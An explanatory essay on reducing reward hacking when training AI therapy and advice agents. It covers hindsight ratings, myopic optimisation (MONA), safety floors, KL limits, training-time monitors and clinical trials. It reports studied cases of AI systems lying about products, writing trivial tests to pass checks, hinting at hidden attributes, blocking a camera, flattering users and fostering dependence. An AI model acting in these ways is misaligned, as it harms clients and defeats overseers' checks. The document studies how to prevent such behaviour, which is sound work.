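A client who is furious with his brother may give a thumbs-up to a reply that endorses revenge, then regret the revenge a week later. A developer could wait a week before asking him to rate the reply. Other designs prevent an agent from earning reward through long plans, set limits that high ratings cannot override, or restrict how far training can change the model. All of these designs still train the agent on a proxy for the client's outcome, so a developer also needs a clinical measure that is not used in training.

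### Asking for the rating later

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested delaying the rating, using chatbots that advise shoppers. For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see the features of the three models on sale. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that they have 8K. In *hindsight simulation*, a language model simulates what she buys and whether it meets her requirement. The evaluator sees this result before giving a rating, so a false claim no longer earns a high one.

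A language model supplied the ratings during training, but the researchers also tested the chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement and could return it, and everyone gave a second rating. The researchers also computed a "true utility", which was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable item, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

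| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. However, the purchases were imaginary and their results came within minutes. On a separate sycophancy test, hindsight training improved the model's score only from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better).

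Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate simulation is acceptable as long as the chatbot's words cannot influence its errors. They can leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt because a television's resolution does not depend on what the chatbot said about it. In therapy, the conversation is the treatment, so a simulator needs it to predict how the client will fare. The agent can then learn to write whatever makes the simulator predict a good outcome.

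Simulator errors that the agent cannot influence would also do damage. If the simulator wrongly predicts that reassurance will cure a client of worrying about the gas, the later rating will reward reassurance just as the immediate one did. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

Instead of using the simulator, a developer could ask real clients to rate the agent's advice a week later. This would be slower, and some clients would not answer, but an uncomfortable suggestion that worked could then earn a good rating. The rating would still measure approval, so an agent that persuaded a client to give up her friends might also be rated well if she remained grateful for the advice.

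### Planning no further than an overseer can see

Because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a reply with later rewards, it can discover harmful plans that take several steps. An agent might encourage dependence in the second week because dependent clients give higher ratings in the sixth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" to remove this incentive. An ordinary agent learns to choose the action *a* with the highest

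*r*(*s*, *a*) + expected later rewards

whereas a MONA agent learns to choose the one with the highest

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what happens next.

Suppose reply A asks a client to bring her worries to the agent before anyone else, and reply B suggests that she call a friend. The immediate reward is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, and the later ratings are worth 3.0 for A and 1.0 for B. Ordinary training counts both, so A scores higher, by 3.6 to 1.5. MONA replaces the later ratings with a clinician's approval. If that approval is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, B scores higher, by 1.0 to 0.1. But if the clinician sees nothing wrong with A and approves of both equally, A scores higher under MONA too.

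Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using exactly the same scores for both:

- A language model wrote test cases and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. With MONA, it did not.
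- In a simple grid game, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and score twice, but with MONA it pushed in one box as intended.

The language-model tasks had only two steps each, far fewer than 240 replies. MONA also does not stop a single reply from earning an undeserved score, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. It also lowers performance, because the agent cannot learn a good plan whose value the overseer fails to foresee. For this reason, they do not recommend it for current systems, whose reward hacking they think developers can still detect and correct.

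The larger problem for therapy is finding an overseer who can judge which replies will help. Clinicians' ratings of competence barely predict recovery, and AI judges tend to miss slow harms. MONA tolerated a good deal of random error in the overseer's judgements in the grid game, but a mistaken belief that most clinicians share is not random and pushes every update in the same direction.

Correcting the overseer by showing her the consequences, as in hindsight simulation, can bring the gaming back. Farquhar and colleagues tried something similar in the loan task. They let a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval, and the model went back to hinting at nationality. They therefore argue that approval should not depend on outcomes, and they criticise hindsight feedback because it does. A therapy developer can't simply follow this advice, since outcomes are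 the best available check on clinicians' beliefs. One compromise is to use trial results to teach overseers which kinds of reply help, without scoring an agent's replies by what later happened to its own clients.

Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With a horizon of 30 replies, roughly one session, the agent could be rewarded for asking a painful question that brings relief later in the session. It would gain less from encouraging dependence that raises its reward a month later, though a longer horizon generally leaves more room for reward hacking.

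### Limits that approval cannot buy off

Most developers who want an agent to be both pleasing and safe add up several scores. Suppose a client recovering from an eating disorder says proudly that she has skipped lunch all week. The reward is 0.7 × approval + 0.3 × clinical quality.

| Reply | Approval | Clinical quality | Weighted sum | Clinical quality of at least 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises her discipline | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | No |
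| Asks with concern about the missed meals | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | Yes |

The praise has the higher sum. If the developer instead requires a clinical quality of at least 0.6 and uses approval only to choose among replies that meet that minimum, the second reply wins. Equal weights would also put the second reply ahead, by 0.65 to 0.55. But a reply with an approval of 1.0 and a clinical quality of 0.4 would then score 0.70 and beat it, because any sum lets a high enough score on one measure make up for a low score on another.

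The reward in *TherapyGym* (2026) lets an agent make up for a safety breach with a small gain in therapeutic skill. An AI judge rates a ten-turn dialogue from 0 to 6 on each of nine therapeutic skills. The reward divides each rating by 6, adds the results, and subtracts 0.1 for each of four kinds of safety breach. One extra point on one skill adds about 0.17, which more than offsets one breach, and three extra points outweigh all four. This calculation doesn't show whether the trained agents made such trades.

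*SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to adjust a chatbot's prompts, has a firmer limit. With quality *q* and safety *s* both between 0 and 1, the reward is

*q*⁶ × *s*⁴

but it falls to zero if a critical safety score, such as the one for violent content, is below a threshold of, for example, 0.8. No amount of quality can rescue such a reply. The formula has a weakness, however. A safe but mediocre reply with *q* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9 earns only 0.01, so training has almost no reason to prefer it to a dangerous one. A very low score for breaches works only if acceptable replies score clearly higher.

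Another approach trains separate models for reward and harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which collects people's preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness separately. It then seeks

the highest average reward, subject to average cost ≤ *d*

where the cost model scores harm and *d* is the limit. In practice, training subtracts λ × cost from the reward and keeps raising λ while the cost exceeds the limit. The price of harm therefore rises until the agent complies, however much approval the harm would have earned. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) sets the same kind of limit on expected costs over a sequence of choices.

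An average can hide harm to a few people. If the limit allows harmful advice in 1% of conversations, an agent can give it to half of the clients in a susceptible 2% and still comply. The therapy agent that Williams and colleagues trained targeted a group of this size. To prevent this, a developer would need to know which groups are vulnerable and set a limit for each. The high-confidence paper seeks a statistical guarantee that the agent stays within its limit, but the guarantee applies only to the cost model's scores, so it does not cover harms the cost model misses.

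In high-risk conversations, *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) rewards an emotional-support agent for choosing a safe strategy and penalises any other choice. After training, the agent assigned higher values to safe strategies in 90.8% of high-risk samples. The paper states that this is not a guarantee, because penalties are finite and the agent sometimes explores at random. Such an agent also needs a safe action to choose, and DeepSAGE had none for a crisis. Zhang and colleagues plan to add actions for crisis escalation and setting boundaries.

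A floor is easiest to define when it rules out plainly dangerous replies. Requiring replies to be "clinically sound" brings back the measurement problem, because a judge has to decide which ones pass. Training also pushes the agent towards the most pleasing replies that barely pass, and the filters Williams and colleagues tried failed in much the same way.

### Limits on how far training can go

If a proxy becomes less reliable as an agent moves away from familiar replies, a developer can make moving away costly. The usual method maximises

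average proxy reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the price.

Suppose the starting model flatters a client 10% of the time and otherwise gives honest advice, and the proxy scores flattery 3 points higher. Without a penalty, training would push flattery towards 100%. With the penalty, the best policy's odds of flattery are the original odds multiplied by e^(3/β).

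| β | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 10 | 13% |

At the same settings, the penalty would hold back the rare reply just as much if it were better therapy instead of flattery.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to restrict the policy more selectively. They train a reward model to ignore features of a reply that do not help predict people's preferences, which may include its length. The model represents each reply as a point in a space of the remaining features. Replies that exploited the reward tended to lie far from the starting model's replies, whereas normal ones stayed close, so they penalise distance from the starting model's replies, relative to the usual spread of those replies. They also flag a reply if fewer than 1% of the starting model's replies would lie as far out,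 and treat a growing share of flagged replies as a reason to stop training.

Miao and colleagues found this pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, and GPT-4 rated the replies as improved. The evidence comes from general assistants, and GPT-4 also identified which replies counted as reward hacking. In a therapy course of 240 replies, an unchanged agent would have two or three replies flagged by chance, so a single flag is little evidence that the agent has changed.

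A more serious problem is that the method detects unfamiliar behaviour, so it may miss flattery. If the starting model already flatters clients, its flattery becomes part of the standard for normal replies. Kirk and colleagues had an AI judge score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, and found that it rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

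The strictest way to limit gaming is to train the model to imitate expert dialogues, without reinforcement learning, as Therabot's developers did. Miao and colleagues note that good demonstrations are expensive and cannot cover everything people want, and that the resulting models often handle unfamiliar requests poorly. Imitation also gives up the chance to learn from clients' results and to do better than the experts. That loss may be small if the only available rewards are user ratings and simulated moods.

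### Checks during training

A developer can also have a second model monitor training for reward hacking, and penalise or discard the replies it flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this on a medical chatbot whose reward gave full credit for agreeing with a physician's answer and partial credit for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. Without monitoring, the chatbot became more inclined to accept patients' mistakes. Simple monitoring helped only partly or not at all. Better-designed monitoring reduced this behaviour to about the level of a chatbot trained without the partial credit, with little loss of accuracy.

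Wong and colleagues caution that they studied one small model and flaws they already knew about, and that monitoring does not replace a well-designed reward. Their medical questions also came with a physician's answer, so they could tell when agreement was a mistake. Developers of therapy agents seldom have such an answer for whether a client needed comfort or a challenge.

### A clinical measure that training never uses

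Even an agent that passes all these tests may not help its clients. To find out, a developer can randomly assign new clients to the old or the new version, track their health outcomes, and keep those results out of the reward. If the new version has better ratings but worse health outcomes, the proxy has failed and the developer should stop training on it.

Kirk and colleagues showed that such a comparison is practical. They assigned 2,028 British adults to five versions of a chatbot, from cold to very warm, for short conversations every weekday over four weeks, and 89% completed the study. People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. After a month, emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between the warm and cold versions (interval −0.05 to 0.05). A developer who trained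 on first-session ratings would have chosen a warmer agent with no measurable gain in emotional health. The participants were members of the public, and clients with a disorder might respond differently.

A comparison group also helps prevent a chatbot feature from being credited with changes it didn't cause. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another used answers to a survey, and a third had no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, changed over the week mainly because they kept using it. Without the third version, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation. Five days is too short to learn much about recovery, but in an earlier two-day pilot the researchers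 had already noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main study.

For the 240-reply course, a developer could train version B of the agent on ratings and compare it with version A, the current agent. Each client would keep the same version for all eight weeks. Someone other than the agent would then collect the PHQ-9 outside the app, and interviewers who do not know which version a client used would assess a random sample of clients. A follow-up at six months would check for relapse.

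Detecting a one-point difference requires 565 clients per version, or about 750 if a quarter never answer. A company with 100 new clients a week would need 15 weeks to enrol both groups and eight more to finish. Combining early measurements into a surrogate index might shorten the wait, if training has not used them either.

Suppose clients rate B higher than A, but their PHQ-9 scores fall by 4 points with B and 5 with A. With 565 answers per version and a standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% confidence interval for B's disadvantage runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The developer should withdraw B and find out why clients rated it higher. If B's disadvantage is 0.2 points, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, and the trial does not show which version is better. The developer therefore has to decide before the trial how large a possible loss is acceptable.

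Small losses can also accumulate. If each of five successive versions is half a point worse than the last, every comparison may look acceptable, yet clients end up 2.5 points worse off than with the original agent. Comparing some new versions directly with the original would show the total loss. Detecting changes in rare harms such as suicide attempts takes far larger samples, so these harms call for individual review as well as averages.

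The clinical measure loses its independence if a developer uses it too often to choose between versions. Among 20 equally good versions with 565 clients each, the one with the best result would appear almost half a point better than average by luck. The chosen version then needs a second trial with new clients.

### The proposal to train for well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to go further and make long-term well-being the aim of training. They argue that every provider of large language models should offer at least one opt-in mode with this aim. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks with them, and a "coach" challenges them.

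The paper describes three sources of reward, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources and ending with the one that takes the most. A judge could score single replies for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A model could predict from part of a conversation how it will turn out. Or people could report later how much they regret, which would let training compare whole conversations by their results. The paper also calls for explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. It acknowledges that reward shaping helps only with credit assignment, and that someone must still specify the long-term aim.

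Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-up surveys first to evaluate models and then, once the surveys are validated, to train them. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it. Training on a survey would remove an independent check, because a survey used as a reward can be gamed like any other reward. A developer who trains on one follow-up measure should keep a different one for evaluation.

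Anderson and colleagues answer four objections. One is that training for immediate preferences is the right default, and they would keep that default for ordinary tasks. Another is that it would be better to change the product than the training, for example with clearer menus and warnings. They reply that a model trained to please will keep working against such features.

The privacy objection is harder to address, because a company must link intimate conversations to follow-up data to connect replies with later health. Anderson and colleagues propose collecting as little data as possible, and only from people who agree. But if one client in five agrees, researchers who need 1,130 answers have to approach 5,650 people, and those who agree may differ from the rest.

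Another worry is paternalism, because an agent overrules a client when it withholds what she asks for. The proposed safeguards are that the agent briefly explains any pushback and lets the client override it. But this override could defeat the treatment of a client with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who will most want to use it when her doubt is at its worst. A therapist would discuss this with her in advance, and an agent could let her decide, while calm, how firmly it should refuse reassurance.

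Finally, someone has to define well-being. Anderson and colleagues use the word in a broad, non-clinical sense and don't commit to one philosophical account, but a reward must be a number. They suggest established questionnaires, including one on satisfaction with life and another on several aspects of flourishing, and these can give conflicting results for the same person. For example, a client who leaves a good job to care for her mother may find her life more meaningful but less satisfying. The paper proposes that companies publish what each mode optimises for and let users choose, though the companies would still write the definitions.
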